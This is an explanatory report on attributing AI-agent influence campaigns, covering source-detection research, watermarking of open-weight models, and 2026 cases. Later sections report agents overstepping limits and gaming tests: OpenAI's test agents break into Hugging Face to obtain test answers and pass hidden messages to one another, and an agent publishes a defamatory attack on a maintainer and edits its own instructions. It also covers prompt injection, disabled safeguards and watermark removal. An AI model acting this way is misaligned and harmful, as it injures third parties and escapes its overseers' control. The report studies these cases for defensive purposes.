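Social media posts usually show when they appeared, so investigators often know more than Shah and Zaman assumed. *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks* (Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli, 2012) showed that a limited number of observers can find a source if each notes when a message arrived and which neighbour sent it. Suppose observers X and Y are at opposite ends of a six-link path, and a message takes about an hour to cross each link. If X gets the message at noon and Y gets it at 2 p.m., the source is probably two links from X and four from Y. The message could instead have joined the path at that point from a side branch, which a third observer could help to check.

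Pinto and colleagues tested how many members of a simulated 100-member network they had to observe to find a message's source 90 percent of the time. They needed 4 to 34 percent of members if they chose the best-connected ones, and 25 to 49 percent if they chose at random. This helps investigators, because popular accounts are the easiest to watch. But a public post rarely shows where its author read the story, so investigators would often know when the story reached an account but not who passed it on.

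A source that sends many messages is easier to find because the random delays average out. Pinto and colleagues proved that the error due to these delays shrinks exponentially with the number of messages, provided the messages spread independently. Zhan and colleagues point out that repeated observations of one message's spread don't meet this condition. Campaigns usually post many stories, which helps the investigator, but the investigator must already have linked those stories to one source by other means.

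*Spy vs. Spy* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2014) proves that, in an idealised network, a messaging system can spread a message so that everyone who holds it is almost equally likely to have written it. The aim was to protect people who post anonymously, including under authoritarian governments. If 1,000 accounts hold the message, an investigator who knows only which accounts those are has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing who wrote it.

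That protection is weaker against an investigator who sees more. Rácz and Richey (2020) studied the same family of messaging systems in *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions*. Given three independent messages from one source, their method identifies the source at least 22 percent of the time if each member has three links, and at least 72 percent if each has ten. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (2015) shows that observers also help. If each member has a 10 percent chance of being an observer, an investigator can identify the source at least 10 percent of the time, however the message spreads, by naming whoever passed it to the first observer it reached.

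### What a text keeps when models retell it

The content of D's post might provide clues that the pattern of spread doesn't. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied what survives when language models pass a text along. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models. At each step, a model rephrased the previous text, took inspiration from it or continued it.

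Rude and abusive language quickly faded to almost nothing. Sentiment changed much less, at least when the models only rephrased the texts. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

To measure how much of a text's original character remained, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to each property:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here s is the share of an initial difference that survives the chain. If s is 0.2, two texts that start 10 points apart end up 2 points apart. If such chains continue, both texts approach the same value, I / (1 − s), which the paper calls an attractor. This value can depend on the model, so after many steps a property such as length may be better evidence of which models relayed the text than of who wrote it. The pull toward the attractor was stronger when the instructions were looser. D retells the story in a local resident's voice,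 which is closer to taking inspiration from a text than to rephrasing it carefully, so the marketing firm's tone would probably not last long.

Facts can last longer. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, then checked individual facts against the original. With news articles and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, facts disappeared more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. One article went through Thai like this:

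| Rounds | The story |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A lorry driver pays a fine after slabs fall off the lorry and wreck a car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | The same, but with one slab and a car worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a rock falls off it |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |

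The number stayed the same through all 100 rounds, although what it referred to changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A search for an unusual number could therefore find related posts even after the story had changed.

The explosion was not in the original, but once it had entered the story, it was still there 50 rounds later. Two posts that share an invented detail like this probably descend from a common version that already contained it. Epidemiologists use mutations in a virus to group cases in much the same way, but Zhan and colleagues caution that closely related samples don't prove that one patient infected the other, because there may be unsampled patients between them. If C's translation had turned a clinic into a hospital, that change would help trace every post that mentioned the hospital back to C, but it wouldn't help trace the message from C back to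 A.

These experiments used models that were small or are now old, and current ones probably preserve facts better. A campaign's message is also unlikely to pass through 100 relays. Over shorter chains, like those Ameen and colleagues tested, the claim itself will often survive, but that does little to identify who said it first if thousands of people are repeating it.

### Why a relay cannot restore what it never received

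Better analysis can find clues that earlier methods missed, but only if they are still in the text. The data-processing inequality implies that if D knows A's story only through C's translation, D's post cannot contain more information about the origin than the translation did, and it may contain less unless D copies everything. Any link or account name that C passed on counts as part of the translation. If C left out a name, no analysis of D's post alone can recover it.

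Zhan and colleagues combine this with Fano's inequality, which converts information into a minimum error rate. If M candidates are equally likely and the evidence contains I bits of information about which is the source, then for any method

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Picking out one of 1,024 accounts takes 10 bits of information. If D's post retains 3 of those bits, any method will name the wrong account at least 60 percent of the time, and possibly much more often.

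An investigator can get around this limit by collecting other retellings of A's story. One might keep an invented doctor's name, while another drops the name and keeps an odd spelling. Together they may contain more information about the origin than either does alone. After examining D's post thoroughly, an investigator is likely to learn more from a second retelling than from testing the same post again.

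### Where networks of agents differ from the theory

Shah and Zaman's method depends on knowing who could have told whom. An agent may find a post through a search or a recommended feed without following its author, so a map of followers can miss the story's route. In the extreme case, any agent can read any other agent's posts. The story could then have started at any account and spread in any order, so all the accounts are equally likely to be the source, judging by the pattern of spread. With 1,000 accounts, the best guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the same as with the hiding scheme, even though nobody tried to hide.

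The theory also assumes that each account gets the story from one neighbour. But D might combine C's translation with a news report and two residents' complaints. Its post would then have four predecessors, and a revealing detail could have come from any of them. Timing is also less reliable, because an agent that checks its feed once an hour adds a delay of up to an hour, regardless of its distance from the source.

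Several agents may also post the same claim without copying each other, perhaps because they all read the same press release. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025), a survey, describes tracing with observers as difficult when a rumour has more than one source. One reason is that among 1,000 accounts there are 1,000 possible single sources but about 166 million possible sets of three.

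Before tracing a message, investigators have to decide which posts belong to the same story. Zhan and colleagues note that grouping posts wrongly can change the list of candidate origins or make one origin look like several. AI agents make this mistake more likely because agents that share a model can write alike without any contact, as the ordinary channels did in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram.

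The published results don't provide an error rate for networks in which messages change as they spread. Shah and Zaman modelled rumours that stay the same, while Perez and colleagues studied single chains and left networks to later work. An investigator could reasonably use these methods to decide which accounts' records to request first, but not to state how likely the top-ranked account is to be the source.

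The start of the story may also be missing from the data, because even a complete collection of posts from one platform leaves out what happened elsewhere. If the marketing firm had first tried the tap-water story in a private chat group, and a stranger's agent had carried it to X, that agent's post would be the earliest there. Every method here that uses only posts from X could then, at best, trace the story to the stranger.

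## What can be traced when campaigns run on open-weight models

An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own machines holds the only records of its inputs and outputs. No vendor can close the account, search for a canary or match a post against stored outputs. The operator can also leave out any watermark that a vendor would add during text generation. LKM and the other influence firms that used closed models left evidence with the vendor, but several campaigns in 2026 reportedly left none.

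### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

The New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 18, 2026) describes Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups that built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then posted about politics with very little human work. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

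Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude. US intelligence officials, technology companies and security researchers investigated who was behind them and concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed and that two private companies ran the Israeli ones. The officials spoke anonymously, and the public evidence that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns used open-weight models comes mainly from them and the researchers. Newspapers in several countries repeated the story, but that isn't independent confirmation.

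Three weeks earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same Iranian network. Meta says it removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and targeted Americans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada, so Meta saw those addresses instead of Iranian ones.

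Both reports describe fake Americans in major cities who tagged journalists and politicians and shared anti-Republican memes. The Times reports that the accounts had nearly 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of the year, the main period Meta's report covers. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also describes the campaign as one Axios had already reported, and the Axios story was about Meta's 35 accounts.

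The two descriptions still differ on key points. Meta says that AI generated some of the content, but its entry on the network doesn't mention agents or open-weight models. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI extensively at scale. Meta links the network to "actors in Iran", while the Times calls it state-backed. Both could be right, because a platform sees accounts and posts but not the model that wrote them, and the officials may have had other sources. Even so, Meta's report does not prove that agents ran the network.

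The accounts attracted more followers than state-backed campaigns usually do, but it's unclear how much influence they had. A Meta spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also sent political figures and news outlets direct messages proposing collaborations, but none of the proposals succeeded.

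### IntelEye and its 10,000 accounts

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that IntelEye's campaign had used agents to create thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's coming national election. They also posted their own content, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him.

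IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed that the firm had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek but denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect that misuse. According to the Israeli news site ynet, Sellek said the firm had bought about 10,000 accounts and that its agents had operated about 1,000 of them. The model chose the topics and wrote the texts without direct human involvement. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they weren't very successful.

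Meta said the same activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms. A spokesperson said Meta's automated detection had removed most of the accounts.

These descriptions are compatible, because Meta described what the accounts did and Sellek described why. A researcher can run a network of fake accounts, and the Israelis who argued with IntelEye's agents were deceived whatever the firm's purpose was. The posts don't show that purpose, because a firm might let a model argue both sides to test it, to attract attention or to show clients what its software could do. A research plan written before the accounts went live would support Sellek's explanation, and a contract with a client would undermine it.

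This makes IntelEye an unusual case for attribution. The firm admits that it operated the accounts, so the first three of the four questions have answers. The model came from DeepSeek, and IntelEye's agents sent the posts. Better tracing of the posts would not help settle the remaining disputes, which are whether anyone commissioned the work and whether "campaign" is the right word for it.

### What led investigators to the originators

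None of these accounts gives a full chain of evidence from the posts to the people responsible. The table separates what the sources state from what one can only infer.

| Evidence | What the sources state | What is inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform records | An internal Meta investigation found the Iranian network | Which signals pointed to Iran |
| Purchased accounts | IntelEye says it bought about 10,000 | That the purchase helped to expose the firm |
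| Proxies and hosting | The Iranian operators used only US and Canadian addresses | That a proxy or hosting company identified its customer |
| Intelligence | US intelligence noticed the campaigns and helped to trace them | That it supplied the evidence of state backing |

Meta probably relied mostly on platform records to link the accounts. It says it identified the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that operators find these hard to mask entirely, even with AI. It doesn't say which of them exposed the Iranian operators. A proxy hides a user's internet address, but a reused device or recovery email could still connect two accounts.

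Meta's report gives more detail about some other networks. Meta found that the Russian campaign Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, had outsourced work to the same contractor. The operators behind the International Burke Institute paid for advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. An investigator could find evidence like this whatever model the operators used.

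Purchased accounts make a campaign harder to trace because their registration records, such as sign-up dates and phone numbers, point to the seller. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes they were stock for later use. Buying in bulk can also help investigators, because a thousand accounts from one batch that become active in the same month are easier to link to each other, and the seller may know who paid. It therefore matters whether IntelEye's agents created their accounts, as the US official said, or took over accounts the firm had bought, as Sellek said.

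The Iranian operators' choice of proxies may have helped American investigators. The proxies hid the operators' location from Meta, but their addresses were in countries where US authorities could more easily seek the customer's details. Axios reported that Meta shared its information on the network with US law enforcement. It isn't publicly known whether anyone then asked the proxy companies for records.

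The claim that the Iranian campaign was state-backed probably rests on intelligence, since Meta published nothing that established a government's role. Outsiders can't check such evidence, and the United States may now have less of it. El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence director's Foreign Malign Influence Center, on the grounds that they restricted free speech.

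When no vendor hosts the model, investigators also lose a source of leads. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared what it had seen in ChatGPT. If the operators had run only a model on their own machines, OpenAI would have had nothing to share.

Operators don't always keep their work on open-weight models separate from their use of closed ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), the user in a case that OpenAI called "Peer Review" edited and debugged code with ChatGPT, and OpenAI noticed references to DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.1 in the code. An operator with a good enough local model has less reason to use a closed one, and local models keep improving.

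CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that foreign efforts to sway the US midterm elections in November appeared minimal overall, but that experts warned some may not have come to light. A self-hosted campaign that avoided the platforms' attention would be especially likely to stay hidden.

### Open models on hosted services

Many campaigns that use open-weight models may still leave records with a company. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and many businesses rent out the hardware or the model.

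| Where the model runs | Who outside the operation has records | What the records might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a company's model service | The hosting company | Account, payment and calls, with prompts and outputs if it keeps them |
| On a server the operator rents | The server company | Account, payment and connection times, but not normally prompts |
| On the operator's own machines | Nobody, as far as the model is concerned | Nothing |

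For an investigator, a company that serves an open model is a vendor like any other, and it can add a watermark because it controls how the model picks each word. "Open-weight" describes what the developer released and doesn't show where a particular copy runs. DeepSeek, for example, also sells access to its models through its own service, so Sellek's statement that IntelEye used DeepSeek doesn't by itself show that IntelEye hosted the model.

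The Times of Israel identifies the second Israeli campaign as the "commercial operation based in Israel" in Meta's report, a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. This network is unlikely to be IntelEye's, because Meta lists targets in France, Togo, the United States and elsewhere but not in Israel. The network automated its comments through one AI platform's API. If this is the campaign the Times meant, some company probably had an account for the operators, even if the model was open-weight.

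Its targets, which include the French municipal elections, Angola, Togo and New York, also overlap with those of BlackCore, the Israeli firm that Viginum traced. Meta doesn't name a firm, and two firms could share targets, but the AI platform's billing records might show whether BlackCore was responsible.

Finding the right company is harder with an open-weight model than with a closed one. If a fingerprint shows that a post came from Claude, the investigator can start with Anthropic. But any of dozens of hosting companies might have served a popular open model, or the campaign might have run it itself. An investigator would need another clue, such as a server address, before making a request.

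A self-hosted agent that runs for months needs a memory, and its software usually writes logs, so police who seize the machine may find more records than a vendor would have kept. But they have to identify the operator first, without the vendor records that would have helped them do so.

### Watermarks in the model's weights

Some researchers want open models to mark their text wherever they run. The developer trains a pattern into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that its text carries the mark by default.

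The obvious way to watermark an open-weight model is to train it to imitate a copy that has an ordinary watermark. The model learns the pattern imperfectly, though, so a detector for the original pattern works less well on its text. In one test by *OpenMarkX*, the detector's AUC fell from 0.99 on the copy's text to 0.84 on the imitator's.

The same paper's method, OpenMark, lets the pattern adapt:

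1. A small second model reads the preceding words and scores every possible next token.
2. The developer trains the two models together. The main model learns to favour high-scoring tokens, while the scoring model moves towards patterns that the main model can learn.
3. The developer releases the main model and keeps the scoring model as a detector.
4. To test a text, the detector averages the scores of its tokens. It counts the text as marked if the average is higher than in 99 percent of a sample of human texts.

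*WoE Wrote It?* (Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to watermark mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The method trains a few secret experts to favour words on a secret green list. In one Qwen model, it used three of 1,020 candidate experts. To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model to see where the secret experts would have been active, then checks whether the words that follow are on the green list more often than an unmarked copy would predict.

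Both methods detect about 92 percent of unaltered texts at a 1 percent false positive rate. The next table shows how much of that detection remained after changes to the model or the text. Its OpenMark figures are for a 5 percent false positive rate, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Watermark | Change | Texts detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMark | 300 steps of further training | 70% |
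| OpenMark | 1,500 steps of further training | 37% |
| OpenMark | Equal blend with an unmarked model | 57% |
| Mixture of experts | 1,000 steps of further training | 60–66% |
| Mixture of experts | A different model trained on the marked model's output | 79–81% |
| Mixture of experts | Paraphrase, on two models | 34.9% and 57.0% |

Further training matters because operators often adapt the models they download, and the operators in the 2026 campaigns had mostly switched off the safeguards. A watermark that survived these changes would be useful against agents that post directly, as IntelEye's did, if their texts were long enough to test. In the tap-water chain, it would help much more with A's post than with D's.

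As with other watermarks, a 1 percent false positive rate is too high to support an accusation. If 100 of 10,000 long posts came from the marked model, the mixture-of-experts detector would flag about 92 of them, along with 99 posts from other sources. If paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 34.9 percent, only about one in four flagged posts would have come from the marked model.

Te Lintelo and colleagues designed their watermark for stolen models and assume that the thief doesn't have an unmarked copy. For that assumption to hold for an open model, the developer would have to mark it before its first release. People can keep using the unmarked models they have already downloaded, including any that the 2026 campaigns relied on.

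The developer would also have to be willing to run the detector for investigators. If a campaign used a Chinese model, investigators would have to ask a Chinese company for help, perhaps with a case against its own government. A positive result would identify the model but not the operator, since every downloaded copy has the same watermark. A developer could give each customer a differently marked copy, but once a customer shared their copy, its mark would no longer show who was using it.

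## Whether there is always an operator behind a campaign

Investigators who trace a message back through relays, vendors and accounts usually expect to find someone at the end who wanted the campaign. But a person can set an agent running without wanting what it goes on to do. The causal origin of a campaign is whoever brought it about, for example by deploying the agents. The intentional origin is whoever meant it to have its effect. In a directed campaign like LKM's, the same people are usually both, even if a hired firm hides its client. The tap-water story could also have started in ways that separate them:

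| Situation | What happened | Causal origin | Intentional origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directed campaign | The firm tells agent A to spread the story | The firm and its client | The firm and its client |
| Coordination beyond instructions | The firm tells ten agents to advertise water filters, and they start repeating one another's scare stories | The firm | Nobody, as far as the scare is concerned |
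| Hijacked agent | A stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and C follows it | The stranger and C's owner | The stranger |
| Unintended harm | A resident asks an agent to get the water tested, and it invents sick children | The resident | Nobody |

Somebody deployed an agent in every row, so each case has an operator. The model's developer is a more distant cause in all four.

### Agents that coordinate without orders

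In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents coordinate by themselves. They simulated a network like X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's politics.

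The researchers compared three settings. In the first, the campaign agents had only the goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also held a planning session every five rounds, in which each agent proposed three recommendations and a separate agent combined them into a ranked list of five.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
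| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), USC's March 2026 announcement of the results, says that a person still sets the goal and designates the agents as a team. That person would be the campaign's intentional origin, even without ordering any re-shares. The announcement's headline is less careful and says that agents could coordinate propaganda "without human direction".

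It's also unclear how much of the improvement in the middle column was spontaneous. The main text says the agents had no explicit coordination guidelines, but an appendix says the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". The goal-only setting is better evidence of spontaneous coordination. There, nothing in a campaign agent's prompt identified its nine teammates, who were only 18 percent of the other accounts, yet 82 percent of its re-shares were of their posts. A common goal and hashtag were apparently enough for the agents to coordinate.

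A detector of coordinated accounts would correctly flag such a group, but an investigator shouldn't conclude that someone was sending the agents orders. The written strategy from their planning sessions could also mislead an investigator, because no person drafted it. The agents' standing instructions would be better evidence of who wanted the campaign.

The simulation used one model and ran each setting only three times. Ballon reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results.

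### The people behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026 and within days was famous for posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and manifestos against humanity. Many people took these as signs that agents were developing ideas of their own.

The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The database exposed about 1.5 million access keys, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. 404 Media described a "huge amount" of the activity as human.

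Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-steered posting from autonomous posting by its timing. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals, here four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

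CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.16. Another with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 10 hours has the same average gap, but its CoV is about 1.1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

| CoV | Classification | Share of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
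| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The other 82 percent of agents had posted too rarely to classify.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent may wake up and not post, which makes the gaps between its posts less regular. If it posts at a random quarter of its wake-ups, its CoV is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, without any human involvement. A single long pause can push a regular agent past 1.0. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give a CoV of about 1.6, so switching off an agent's computer for a weekend might make the agent look human-influenced.

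Li had no agents of known status to test the method on, and relied mainly on a shutdown of Moltbook. After the leak, the site closed for 44 hours by Li's count (the times given in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart) and cancelled every agent's login, so people had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as evidence that people were steering the irregular agents, but it may show only that their owners were paying attention. Li also explains a jump in regular posting after the restart by saying that autonomous agents needed no reconnection and came back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

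The results for the famous posts are more convincing. Li traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly regular agent. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all began with irregular agents. Agents also wrote a great deal about "my human", but Moltbook's instruction file included a suggestion that they share something they had helped their human with, so this theme came from the platform rather than from any agent's operator.

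Even a perfect timing test would show only whether people intervened while an agent was running. If an operator told an agent to spread a false story and then left it alone, Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous, even though the operator intended every post.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that agents on Moltbook formed a collective by themselves, since they barely adapted to one another and none kept a lasting influence over the rest. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), by contrast, cites work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kinds of posts that others upvoted. The USC agents had a common goal and Moltbook's generally did not, which may explain why only the USC agents behaved like a campaign.

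### When a stranger gives the instructions

Prompt injection lets a stranger direct someone else's agent. According to Li, the Simula Research Laboratory found injected instructions in 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content.

Suppose C's owner set it up to translate local news, and a stranger plants an instruction to retell the tap-water story as established fact. An agent identifier or a canary search identifies the deployer, so either would lead to C's owner, who knows nothing about the campaign. The vendor's log would be more useful, since it should contain the planted instruction as C received it. An investigator could then look for the page it came from and try to find out who wrote that page. Without a record of what C read, the owner would struggle to prove that the instruction came from outside.

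*Who Owns This Agent?* classifies hijackings as unintentional harm because the operator didn't seek the result. This classification is reasonable for judging how hard the operator will try to avoid detection, but it is misleading for attribution, because the hijacker did intend the harm and is the person investigators most need to find.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Willison (2026) noted that the agent's profile had the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. The case shows how hard it is to establish intent even when an operator comes forward, although one post by a recognisable AI agent isn't an influence campaign.

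Nobody traced the operator. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they wished, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He also published the agent's activity record, which showed it working day and night for 59 hours and posting the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that the software was running by itself, but it doesn't show what the operator had told it to do.

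The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. IntelEye gave a similar explanation for its fake accounts. Shambaugh included the operator's statement in a later post, which the AI Incident Database has reproduced. The operator claimed to have sent mostly replies of five to ten words, and to have neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator had switched the agent between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. This would also have made a search of vendors' records harder.

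The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." But the agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. An investigator could therefore have the agent's exact instructions and still not know whether a person wrote them.

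Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had posed as an AI. He noted that the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, had reason to play down their role, and might have invented the file. His estimates seem reasonable, but they rest largely on unverified statements from someone whose name is still not public.

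404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it.

### How two investigations found the same source

In the case of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the operator was a well-known company. In *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

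The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company discovered that its own agents were responsible:

1. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
2. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and it alerted Hugging Face.
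3. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source on July 21. The attribution is strong because the credentials, the server name and the outside account all matched across two companies' records. But it depended on OpenAI noticing the activity, contacting the victim and admitting the result, which a hostile operator would have had no reason to do.

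OpenAI says the actions were unintended and no human directed them. The models were trying to get the answers to a test. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages, divided up the work and sometimes adopted one another's goals.

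People still made decisions that mattered. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages. In late June, staff traced similar activity to the same kind of test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Nobody at the company meant to attack Hugging Face, but the company may still have been careless.

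### Whom an attribution should name

The deployer is usually the best person to name first, because deployers choose to run the agent, hold its accounts and can switch it off. *Who Owns This Agent?* defines agent attribution as identifying the operator responsible for deploying the agent, and Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and liable. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account argued against this, saying that its operator had given corrective guidance only after the attack and had few ways to discipline an autonomous agent. But the operator could have shut the agent down and instead kept it running for six days after the attack. A stronger objection is that naming the deployer of a hijacked agent would accuse someone who may also be a victim.

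Naming whoever gave the instructions comes closer to what people usually mean by "who is behind this?" It would identify the client in a directed campaign and the stranger in a hijacking. But an agent may take instructions from its operator, the platform, a file it has edited itself and other agents. In the Hugging Face case, some of the instructions came from other agents on the message board, so tracing them would not have led to a person who wanted the intrusion.

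There is also a case for naming the developer, because training can produce behaviour that no customer asked for. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI didn't have to divide the responsibility because it was the developer, the deployer and the source of the original task, which are usually different parties. Training is a likely cause if a model does the same harmful thing for many unrelated operators, but if it does so for only one, that operator's instructions are a more likely explanation. MJ Rathbun used several companies' models, so it would be hard to know which developer to name.

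Sometimes nobody intended the campaign. The evaluation group METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. Such an investigation can be useful even if it finds no culprit, because it can show which instruction or training method to change, or which safeguard to add.

Operators have a reason to say that the AI ran a campaign on its own, and on Moltbook people passed off their own ideas as the agents'. Investigators shouldn't conclude that nobody intended a campaign just because they found no orders. To support that conclusion, they would need records of the agent's original instructions, later changes to them and the operator's messages, preferably obtained from someone other than the operator. Without those records, a report can still name the deployer and leave the question of intent open.

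## How false flags mislead attribution and which evidence resists them

An operator who expects an investigation can plant misleading evidence. In the tap-water example, the marketing firm could rent a server in Moscow and have its agents use Russian turns of phrase. A reporter who found both clues and correctly recognized them as Russian would still accuse the wrong country.

### Hiding, posing and framing

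Most deception about a campaign's origin is less ambitious than a false flag and only removes evidence of who the operator is. For example, the promoters of the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to leave no linguistic trace of Russian. Removing a state outlet's name from a republished article also hides the origin.

An operator can also invent an identity that doesn't belong to a real person or group. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. If the pose works, readers believe ordinary Americans wrote the posts and don't look for an operator behind them.

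Framing, the only false flag in the strict sense, means planting evidence against a specific party that had no part in the campaign. It is harder than posing because the framed party has a real history that investigators can compare with the planted evidence. It also does more damage when it works, because investigators accuse someone innocent instead of leaving the case open.

It isn't always clear whether an operator's claimed origin is a disguise. The Burke Institute presented itself as Israeli. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* relays a Der Spiegel report that online evidence links the institute to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds and alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. If the link is real, an investigator who dismissed the Israeli address as a disguise would have missed a lead.

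### TV5Monde and the CyberCaliphate

On April 8, 2015, hackers forced the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and the station took 18 hours to resume full operations, according to SecurityWeek. The hackers took over its Facebook page, where they threatened French soldiers in the name of the "CyberCaliphate" and posted what they said were identity cards and CVs of soldiers' relatives. The authorities called the attack a likely terrorist act, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* classifies it as a false flag.

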